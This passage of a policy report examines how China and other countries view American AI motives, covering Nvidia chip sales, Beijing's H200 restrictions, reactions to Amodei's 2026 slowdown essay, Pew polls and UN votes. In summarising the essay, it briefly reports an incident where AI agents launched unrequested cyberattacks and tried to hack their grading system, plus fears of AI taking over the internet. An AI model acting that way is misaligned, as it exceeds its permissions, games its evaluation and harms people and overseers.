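Lutnick's remark was probably not the main cause, because Beijing also turned against a chip that nobody had described as addictive. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025), which again relied on the Financial Times. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) adds that Beijing had found Nvidia in breach of Chinese antitrust law only days before.

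The H200 is a better test because Chinese companies badly wanted it for training. In January 2026, the week Washington formally approved the chip's export, Chinese customs officials told customs agents that it could not enter the country. Other officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless they had to. One person told Reuters that the officials' wording was so severe that it was basically a ban, though this could change (DW, in Chinese, *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境*).

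The officials gave no reason. DW also cites two American analysts who suspected China was bargaining. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group thought Beijing wanted larger concessions on technology controls around Trump's planned visit in April. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing saw Washington as desperate to sell and therefore open to pressure.

China relaxed the ban in July 2026, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a compromise to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Companies also had to explain why a Chinese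 chip would not meet their needs.

Deliveries have been slow. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first shipments to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, but Beijing had not yet approved imports of the 600,000 in Hong Kong, according to people who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

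China's policy of replacing foreign chips explains this pattern best. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference, where they are adequate, and made exceptions for training, where they aren't. Resentment of Lutnick wouldn't explain that distinction. Worries about backdoors don't fully explain it either, since they would apply to training too, although Beijing could reasonably tolerate a risk in a few data centres that it wouldn't accept nationwide. Bargaining could explain the timing of the January ban, but the exceptions that followed were for the work Chinese chips did worst.

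Chinese companies seem to care very little about American rhetoric, and the reluctance to buy American chips came from the government. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

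The H200 isn't a perfect comparison, because the American motive remained. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Huang was still arguing in November 2026 that sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. Chinese leaders who took offence in 2025 may also have stayed offended. But with no new insult on record, they treated a far better chip much as they had treated the H20, and made exceptions only where they needed it. Lutnick's remark may explain why Beijing moved in July 2025 rather than some months later, but it explains little of what Beijing did afterwards.

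### Refusing a sale and refusing a treaty

The H20 case involved a sales offer that China could decline, and Lutnick stated an unattractive motive for it. The case is good evidence that a stated motive can help spoil an offer, but weak evidence that general talk of dominance would spoil a treaty.

The United States can deny China chips without China's consent, but China would decide for itself whether to join a treaty. Joining would bring limits on American companies, which buying chips cannot do, and a Chinese leader who found Lutnick insulting might still want those limits very much. A closer parallel to the H20 affair would be an American official saying on television that the purpose of a safety treaty was to keep China behind. After that affair, it would be unwise to assume that Beijing would ignore such a remark.

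The episode bears on one part of a treaty, the promise of chips for members. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids members to train large models, so they would use most of their imported chips for inference. Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference, and it has made exceptions for American ones mainly so that companies can train frontier models, which the treaty would stop. The promise of chips might therefore be worth much less to China than to a country with no chip industry.

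For the same reason, the threat of losing access to chips would frighten Beijing less than one would expect from the supply figures. China is far behind in computing power, but its leaders have protected their own chipmakers even though this kept the country further behind than it had to be.

### What Chinese officials cite

Chinese officials who accuse the United States of containment generally point to its actions rather than its statements. In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip controls that the Commerce Department had introduced two months earlier. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Both events happened well before AI dominance became an official American aim. Neither China's 2023 initiative nor its 2025 action plan quotes an American official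 or document.

Diplomats have reasons to avoid quoting a rival's speeches, so this doesn't prove that nobody in Beijing reads them. The Cyberspace Administration did rely on American experts when it summoned Nvidia, but for information about the chips' capabilities, not Washington's aims. Beijing also seems to pay attention to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Much better evidence than these scattered examples would be a count of how often Chinese ministries and academic journals quote American speeches when they allege containment, compared with how often they cite export rules.

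One American phrase has entered Chinese diplomacy. Jake Sullivan used to describe Biden's controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies, and he intended this as reassurance. Chinese officials took it up as a criticism, and in November 2024 Xi told Biden in Lima that a major country should not behave that way.

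## How did China react to a safety slowdown that included chip denial?

The H20 dispute was about a sale, but in September 2026 Chinese officials and commentators faced a proposal closer to a treaty. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down for safety and asking Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

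### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack into the system grading their work. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if companies delayed the most dangerous models by even a year or two.

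He didn't ask anyone to stop training models. Companies would continue, but take enough time to make each model safe. His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
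3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

China has a role only in the third step. MIRI's draft treaty, by comparison, would ban large training runs outright and give China a veto over most decisions.

Amodei made more concrete requests to Washington, asking it to keep powerful AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also wanted it to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in other countries. He wanted action against distillation too, which is training a model on a better model's answers.

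These restrictions are meant to allow a longer slowdown. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's rule that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In a hypothetical case, American companies with a nine-month lead could spend up to nine extra months on safety before China caught up. If chip denial extended the lead to eighteen months, they could spend up to eighteen.

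The safety argument for chip denial is coherent, and someone with no interest in American power could make it. It looks much worse from Beijing, because the extra time for American safety work comes from holding China back. Even if American companies used all of that time for safety work, China would only catch up.

Amodei also wanted the lead for its own sake. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that the restrictions would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he expected AI to matter most geopolitically. He thought a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world because Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were avoiding, and because China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

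Bauschard finds a contradiction in this. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes it will obey whichever government owns it. He could consistently hold both fears if he thinks either outcome is possible. But a large American lead protects much less against loss of control than against an obedient AI in Chinese hands, unless the Americans use the lead to work on safety.

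Yet Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). He was therefore asking the United States to widen its lead over a country whose cooperation his plan required.

Chinese readers who followed Anthropic had already seen it argue for chip denial. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). In an earlier paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic had argued that stricter controls might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. It might help if Chinese leaders concluded that they couldn't win the race and would rather negotiate, but they might also wait until they had caught up.

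### The ministries

On Monday 14 September, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, about the essay. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together.

This was a fairly restrained answer to an essay that called a Chinese lead a danger to the world. Guo criticised the confrontation but not the idea of slowing down. The ministry had good reason to be careful, since Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet ten days later and were expected to discuss AI. Its wording also fits what China has said about AI governance since 2023, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders thought of Amodei's plan.

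Whether the Ministry of Commerce reacted is less clear. Stan reported on 14 September that it had criticised the essay. A Global Times article published just after midnight that day cited only a ministry statement from some days before the essay appeared. That statement rejected American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling US models on an industrial scale. The ministry may have commented again later on the 14th, or Stan may have linked the older statement to the essay. The older statement is part of a commercial dispute and can't count as a reaction to a safety proposal.

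Some Chinese officials were worried about AI for their own reasons. Castillo and Chan mention a recent article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage "AI security risks". He may mean foreign spying or political unrest, as well as AI that people can't control. Still, his article is a reason to doubt that Beijing sees every warning about AI as an American invention.

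### Global Times and its experts

Global Times, a nationalist state-run newspaper, was much harsher. In an editorial on 13 September, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the real agenda was to curb China's AI development. Its reporters counted twelve mentions of China in the essay.

The paper's news article quoted several Chinese experts with different objections. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, called Amodei's argument contradictory because Amodei admitted that a global slowdown needed China's cooperation while seeking restrictions to widen the American lead. Xiang's objection is accurate, and it matters most for a treaty.

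Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, said Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology because they give away models that compete with Anthropic's on price and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, thought technology companies had an incentive to exaggerate the dangers of AI because this makes them look like strategic assets and raises their valuations.

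Some Americans also distrusted the combination of safety and chip denial, and made similar accusations. The paper quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei was making the case for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war, and noted that he had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

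The Global Times article also promotes China's open models, which it says people have downloaded more than ten billion times, and an AI conference in Shanghai. The paper was arguing for a position and may well have chosen experts who agreed with it. Its coverage is good evidence of which arguments Chinese state media consider useful against a proposal like this one, but poor evidence of how Chinese leaders would answer a formal offer.

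Xiang said that Amodei's position reflected the views of some American officials who wanted to contain China. The paper gave the example of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called it critical to keep the American lead in AI. Amodei had made the connection easy by citing Bessent with approval. The exchange bears directly on whether talk of dominance discredits safety claims, because a Chinese commentator used an official's remarks about leading in AI to explain a private citizen's safety argument.

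### Do the American camps share one aim?

Two days later the newspaper extended the argument to American politics as a whole. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported that Chinese experts believed the people who wanted to slow AI down and the officials who refused were both trying to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony.

Amodei and Bessent both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and Amodei said one advantage of coordinated pacing was that America wouldn't have to give up its lead. A Chinese official looking only for Americans who would accept parity wouldn't have found any in either camp.

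But the two camps disagreed about what American companies should have to do. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei wanted governments to force companies to admit outside evaluators. Trump played down calls for his administration to intervene, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Four days before the essay appeared, Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

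Some opponents thought a slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump for this reason. If both camps were only looking for the best way to contain China, at least one had badly misjudged its own proposal. Anyone who cared only about containment could have asked for the chip restrictions without the slowdown, which uses up part of the lead the restrictions create.

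The camps' positions on chips are also the reverse of what the theory predicts. Amodei, who advocated slowing down, wanted no powerful chips to go to China. The Trump administration, which refused to slow down, had approved hundreds of thousands of them for Chinese companies, which is hard to reconcile with a shared aim of containing China. Amodei's stricter position is bad news for anyone who hopes that China would find a safety-minded American government easier to deal with.

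In Qi's article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua makes a better argument than the one in the headline. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Inspectors could prove this prediction wrong, because it is about behaviour. Amodei's plan includes inspectors, but his example was METR, an American nonprofit. A Chinese planner who suspected a trick would have to rely on one American organisation's account of another.

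The article also cites a Stanford estimate that the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. Qi presents this as the reason for American anxiety. It has an awkward consequence for Amodei too. If the gap is really that small, his own rule leaves American companies very little room to slow down, and the plan depends almost entirely on either chip denial or an agreement with China. (A gap in test scores doesn't translate neatly into months, so the room may be larger than the figure suggests.)

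### Engineers

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that Chinese AI researchers were unsympathetic to Amodei, even though they read the same papers as their American colleagues and meet them at conferences.

Her main example is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He published it on 13 September, after DeepSeek released a new model, and it went viral. Liu imagined two futures. In one, AI makes everyone much better off. In the other, which he named after the video game Cyberpunk 2077, a few technology companies control most resources and almost everyone else has only weak AI. He thought Anthropic would bring about the second, and wrote that its control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

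Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against China. Several prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. Most comments under the post and on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, forums where Chinese technologists gather, supported Liu. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others thought Amodei's warnings about AI were alarmist and stale.

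Liu nevertheless described much the same trap as Amodei. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to match his ability within six months to a year. He regrets this but feels he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", because if he held back, other companies would build the same systems and he would still lose his career.

If Liu could be sure that everyone else was slowing down too, he would lose most of his reason for continuing, and a treaty is supposed to provide that assurance. He opposed Anthropic permanently holding the best AI, so an American slowdown that depended on a wider American lead would not reassure him.

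Zhang distinguishes these engineers from political analysts in Beijing, who study company accounts and opinion polls to explain what Americans do, and look for a coordinated plot against China. She thinks the analysts underestimate how sincerely many Americans believe what they say. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee who had long worked around AI about Amodei's view that democracies should dominate a technology this powerful, and so should deny chips to China. He was baffled, and asked whether there was really nothing more to it.

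Until recently, Zhang writes, the engineers believed that they shared technological ideals and business sense with their American counterparts. Now many were concluding that Americans in the field were motivated only by hostility to China. This could matter a great deal for a treaty, because any Chinese government would ask its own engineers whether the danger was real and whether an inspection system could work. If those engineers regard the leading American advocate of AI safety as an enemy, his warnings will count for less in Beijing, even when they are correct.

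Zhang's evidence has limits. People who comment on a DeepSeek researcher's blog are likely to be fans of the company, and she describes the mood on the forums without counting opinions. Censorship also shapes what appears there. Liu broke off a sentence about communism because he worried it wouldn't get past the censors. Chinese engineers who agreed with Amodei would also have had little reason to say so publicly that week.

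The hostility predated this essay. Amodei had already argued for export controls in an essay after DeepSeek's breakthrough, and a Chinese AI engineer wrote a long rebuttal, which Geopolitechs translated in *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer thought the debate was really about technological sovereignty and economic power. By September 2026 many readers already knew Amodei as the man who wanted to cut off China's chips, and they would probably have distrusted him whatever he wrote about safety.

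### Calls for dialogue

Several of the critics wanted talks. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's think tank, told Qi that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies especially needed to coordinate. He blamed the difficulty of coordinating on American zero-sum thinking, saying that Americans assume other countries will do to them what Americans would do to others. Xiang also said that developing AI required global cooperation.

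Their position leaves more room for a treaty than the one Bessent attributed to China, though favouring dialogue commits them to little and neither man named a limit that China should accept. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says he often hears from people worried about AI safety that America can't slow down unless China does, that China won't, and that America therefore can't. The reaction to Amodei is weak evidence that China won't slow down, because he never offered it a slowdown on equal terms. His Chinese critics rejected a plan to put their country further behind, as people in almost any country would have.

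### Would a neutral proposal have fared better?

Amodei stated the competitive aim himself, so nobody had to infer it from Washington's record. The case therefore can't show whether that record would undermine a neutral proposal. He was also a private citizen, so Beijing could dismiss his essay without giving anything up, whereas it would have a lot to lose by rejecting a formal American offer to limit American companies.

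The objections that depended on the competitive aim are those that would not have applied if Amodei had proposed that both countries slow down equally under inspection, without the chip restrictions or the wider lead.

| Objection | Critic | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| He wants China's cooperation and also wants to hold it back | Xiang Ligang | No |
| He wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese rivals | Xiao Qian | Partly, since a slowdown would also protect established companies |
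| AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their value | Liu Shaoshan | Yes |
| American companies will keep running while others slow down | Ma Jihua | Only if Chinese inspectors couldn't check |
| A few companies will control the best AI | Liu Shengyu | Yes, especially if the rules restricted open models |

The strongest objection would disappear, and another would become testable. Complaints about commercial motives would mostly remain, because they apply to any company that warns about its own product. They would apply less to a government, but still to some extent to the US government, which takes a share of chip revenue and promotes AI exports.

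Anthropic had earlier made a more equal proposal in a report on AI that improves itself. It argued that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need well-resourced companies "in multiple countries" to agree (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). A centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai analysed the proposal and described the reasoning as pragmatic. It accurately reported the conditions, including that companies in several countries would have to stop at the same time and under verification, and concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

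The Fudan analysts then turned to the company's motives, under the heading "Long-Term Positioning: Anthropic's Early Construction of an AI Safety Narrative". Even a reciprocal proposal led Chinese readers to ask what Anthropic stood to gain. The analysts' tone was much calmer than that of the September editorials, which suggests that reciprocity helped. But this is weak evidence, because university researchers usually write more calmly than newspaper editors, and the report they were discussing drew less attention.

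In October, the American legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would never accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. He therefore wanted the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and to give up the throttling in return for pacing. This is still coercion, which Beijing says it opposes, and a Chinese newspaper could attack it in much the same words. But this threat should end once China agrees to slow down, whereas Amodei's restrictions were meant to widen the American lead, and that reason for keeping them would remain even if China agreed.

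## How do countries outside the rivalry see American motives?

Most of the governments that would have to decide whether to join an AI treaty are neither American nor Chinese. Amodei's critics in China were responding to a plan aimed at their country, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would deny AI chips to every state that stayed out, including those that have no dispute with the United States. There is little direct evidence of what these governments think the United States wants, so their views mostly have to be inferred from what their people tell pollsters, how their diplomats vote and whose AI they buy.

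### What people tell pollsters

The most useful survey is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 3,605 Americans answered the same question in late March.

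Across 25 countries, a median of 55% of people had at least some trust in their own country, 53% in the European Union, 37% in the United States and 27% in China.

Trust varied very widely around those medians. In Nigeria, 79% of people trusted the United States, as did 64% in India, but only 25% in Sweden and 21% in France did. In eight countries, including Nigeria, India and Indonesia, people were more likely to trust the United States to regulate AI than Americans were (44%). Several of the lowest ratings came from US allies, so the results don't fit a simple division between loyal allies and a suspicious developing world.

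People in six countries trusted China more than the United States:

| Country | Trust China to regulate AI | Trust the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 38% | 24% |
| Indonesia | 64% | 54% |
| Turkey | 32% | 23% |
| South Africa | 57% | 50% |
| Argentina | 39% | 35% |
| Italy | 33% | 32% |

Nigerians trusted the two powers equally. Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average, so the gaps in Argentina and Italy are too small to mean much. In Indonesia and South Africa, at least half of the public trusted the United States as well, which suggests that many people there viewed both powers favorably.

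Pew started these interviews before Trump took office and finished them before the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, so the survey can't measure how the plan affected foreign opinion. It is also a poor measure of how people see American motives, because a Nigerian could believe both that Washington would regulate AI effectively and that it would do so for America's benefit.

Many respondents also knew very little about AI. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about it, yet 62% trusted the United States to regulate it. Respondents were presumably answering from their general opinion of America. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* shows the same pattern in Turkey, where 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

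If general opinion drives the answers, the 2025 figures are probably out of date, because that opinion has since changed a lot. Pew polled 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, found that the United States was still more popular than China in only six countries, among them India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. Silver said it was the first time in roughly 20 years of Pew's polling that China had been the more popular, according to the American radio station WRVO (2026).

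*Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compares the same interviews with the previous year's. Favourable views of the United States fell by ten points or more in Indonesia, Italy, South Africa and Turkey, which had all trusted China more on AI in 2025, but rose from 29% to 40% in Mexico. A new AI survey would probably find lower trust in the United States in most of the countries in the table, though Mexico might be an exception.

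None of this shows that talk of AI dominance caused the fall. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and most or all of the interviews in every country took place after that. Wike and colleagues found signs that opinion of America worsened in some countries as the war went on. Respondents were also unhappy about tariffs, Gaza and Greenland. It would be very hard to separate the effect of one phrase about AI from the effects of the war and these other issues.

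Two of the 2026 questions relate more directly to motives. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% said the same of China. Across all 36 countries, a median of 32% thought the United States took the interests of countries like theirs into account. National figures ranged from 8% in Sweden to 74% in the Philippines, with Kenya at 68%. Someone who already thinks America interferes too much and ignores other people's interests would readily see a refusal to sell chips as another example of this, whatever Washington had said about AI.

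### What Southeast Asian elites prefer

Officials, rather than the public, decide whether to sign treaties, so surveys of officials and experts are useful. For *The State of Southeast Asia*, Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveyed 2,008 people in government, business, research, the media and similar fields. The survey ran in January and February 2026, about six months after the Action Plan.

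More respondents trusted the United States (44.0%) than China (39.8%). But if their region were forced to side with one of them, 52.0% would choose China and 48.0% the United States. China's economic weight probably explains the difference, since 55.9% named it the most influential economic power in the region.

Four-point gaps don't deserve much weight, and the one on the second question has reversed since 2025, when the United States was ahead. The average also gives every country equal weight, so about 66 people from Timor-Leste count for as much as 246 from Singapore. Still, if trust decided alignment, both answers should have favored the same country.

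On AI in particular, *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), a national online survey by the Singapore research school RSIS, found that Singaporeans had low confidence in the United States, China and international organisations. They trusted Singapore's own government, universities and armed forces much more. This gives reason to doubt that an international inspectorate would settle arguments about American motives. Singaporeans might want their own scientists to check the inspectors' work.

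Perceptions of who leads in AI bear on how American talk of "dominance" sounds abroad. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reported that people in much of the world now see China as the leading AI power. Public First's poll measured which country people think is ahead, so it doesn't show which one they trust. But somebody who believes China is already winning could easily see American efforts to deny it chips as an attempt to slow down the leader.

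### How governments vote

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the risks and benefits of AI, and a regular global dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

The United States could have forced a vote on the resolution about the AI panel, but it let the resolution pass without one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that, at the same meeting, the American representative demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. A month after the Action Plan, then, Washington did not think the AI panel was worth opposing in a vote, though letting a resolution pass is not the same as supporting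 it.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to stay away from technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

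The 117 to 2 vote for the panel is weak evidence of opposition to American dominance. American allies in Europe voted yes, Newsday reported, and the European Union welcomed the panel in a statement also made on behalf of Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. These governments hadn't turned against the United States. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Voting yes also committed governments to little, since the panel writes reports and can't restrict anyone.

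The vote is better evidence that almost no government shares Washington's objection to discussing AI at the UN. The American representative's reason for objecting also matters for a later treaty, because she presented AI as a field of competition that an international body should stay out of. If a later administration asked the same Assembly to support chip denial on safety grounds, diplomats could quote her in opposing the request.

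Speaking for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that works with China at the UN, Uruguay's representative asked for international rules that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". Iraq had made much the same demand for the group in August and had also asked for fair access to the technology. Neither statement was about American motives, but both would be a problem for MIRI's draft, which leaves amendments to the United States and China. Washington could be sincere about safety and still not give developing countries the role they are asking for.

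The panel may help a treaty in a small way. Its members come from many regions and serve in a personal capacity, so if they concluded that a certain kind of AI was too dangerous to build, a Brazilian or Indonesian government would have reason to believe it even without trusting Washington. But the panel could not say whether a particular refusal to sell chips was justified. The United States also voted against the panel, so an American negotiator would find it awkward to quote its findings.

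### What everyone signed in New Delhi

Four days after that vote, delegates from more than 100 countries began arriving in New Delhi for the AI summit where Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's final declaration, after refusing to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that it joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union and every member of the G7.

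The US and China could both agree to the New Delhi Declaration mostly because of its wording. It refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks and concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the declaration leaves out frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The declarations from the first two summits, at Bletchley Park and Seoul, had covered it. The two powers therefore agreed on a text that didn't mention the models a safety treaty would restrict.

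Brookings sees in the US signature some openness to voluntary cooperation. That seems fair, but the declaration binds nobody, so a government bent on dominance could have signed it just as readily. It is better evidence of what the other signatories wanted. The host and many of the guests wanted access to AI far more than limits on it, and the declaration is about access.

### Rival meanings of sovereignty

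Officials at New Delhi talked about dependence mostly in terms of "sovereignty", but they meant different things by it. IAPS distinguishes three versions, including India's and France's. India meant building its own AI from the ground up, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that data belongs to those who generate it. France meant independence from a few powerful technology companies. President Emmanuel Macron praised India for developing small models that run on smartphones, and said that India and Europe had both chosen independence.

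The American version of AI sovereignty was more convenient for American exporters. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios defines real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people. He urged countries not to aim for complete self-sufficiency. That advice was reasonable, since almost no country can make everything from chips to applications. Brookings and its European partners had reached the same conclusion in a report, which recommended that governments identify the foreign suppliers they depend on and then find additional ones.

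In a position paper it took to the UN in July 2026, China said that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*).

A treaty that capped training runs would conflict with India's AI ambitions, whoever proposed it. India's AI summit brought the country more than $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure, and the government used it to launch models developed at home. Under MIRI's draft treaty, even a medium-sized Indian model would need American and Chinese approval. India was among the countries friendliest to the United States in both of Pew's surveys, so distrust of America is unlikely to be its main objection. Indian officials would more likely complain that the treaty would restrict AI development just as India was becoming able to take part in it.

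### What governments buy

By 2026 the United States and China each had their own international AI group. The American-led one, Pax Silica, coordinates countries' work on AI supply chains, with China as its unstated target. China's is the World AI Cooperation Organisation.

Kazakhstan has joined both the US and Chinese AI blocs. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai to make his country a founding member of the Chinese organisation. AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that a deal involving Nvidia could bring in as much as $10 billion for a large group of data centres, and that Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025. Kazakhstan can bargain because it has cheap electricity and minerals that both sides want. "Everyone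 is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, though she also thought Kazakhstan's position was very precarious.

Saudi Arabia depends on America for advanced chips because it has few alternatives, but it has a choice of AI models and has gone elsewhere for one. It has a chip deal with Nvidia, and in September 2026 the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model. This is a sensible hedge because a chip supplier can stop deliveries or refuse to sell the next generation, whereas nobody can take back an open model once a customer has downloaded it.

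Indonesia joined the Chinese organisation in July. *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) cites analysts who warned that the country could lose access to American models as a result. When Mari Pangestu, the vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, was asked about the choice in October, she said, "We should be able to be part of both," and that Indonesia would then "choose the best system".

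Three weeks later the Commerce Department put Indonesia on its list of five countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Some Indonesians may suspect this was a punishment, but the list is weak evidence for that. It also includes Singapore, which in late October was still considering whether to join the Chinese organisation. The stated reason for the list is that chips are being diverted to China, which is a real problem in the region.

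Washington has been less willing than Beijing to let countries belong to both blocs. In August, according to Stanciuc, American officials were drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they had to choose. By October the State Department was saying publicly that no country could be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it played a substantial part in efforts to advance "a competing vision for super intelligence". Beijing also puts pressure on its neighbours. Dylan Loh, a political scientist quoted in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), thought both powers had long applied such pressure but had become "much more prepared" to do so in public.

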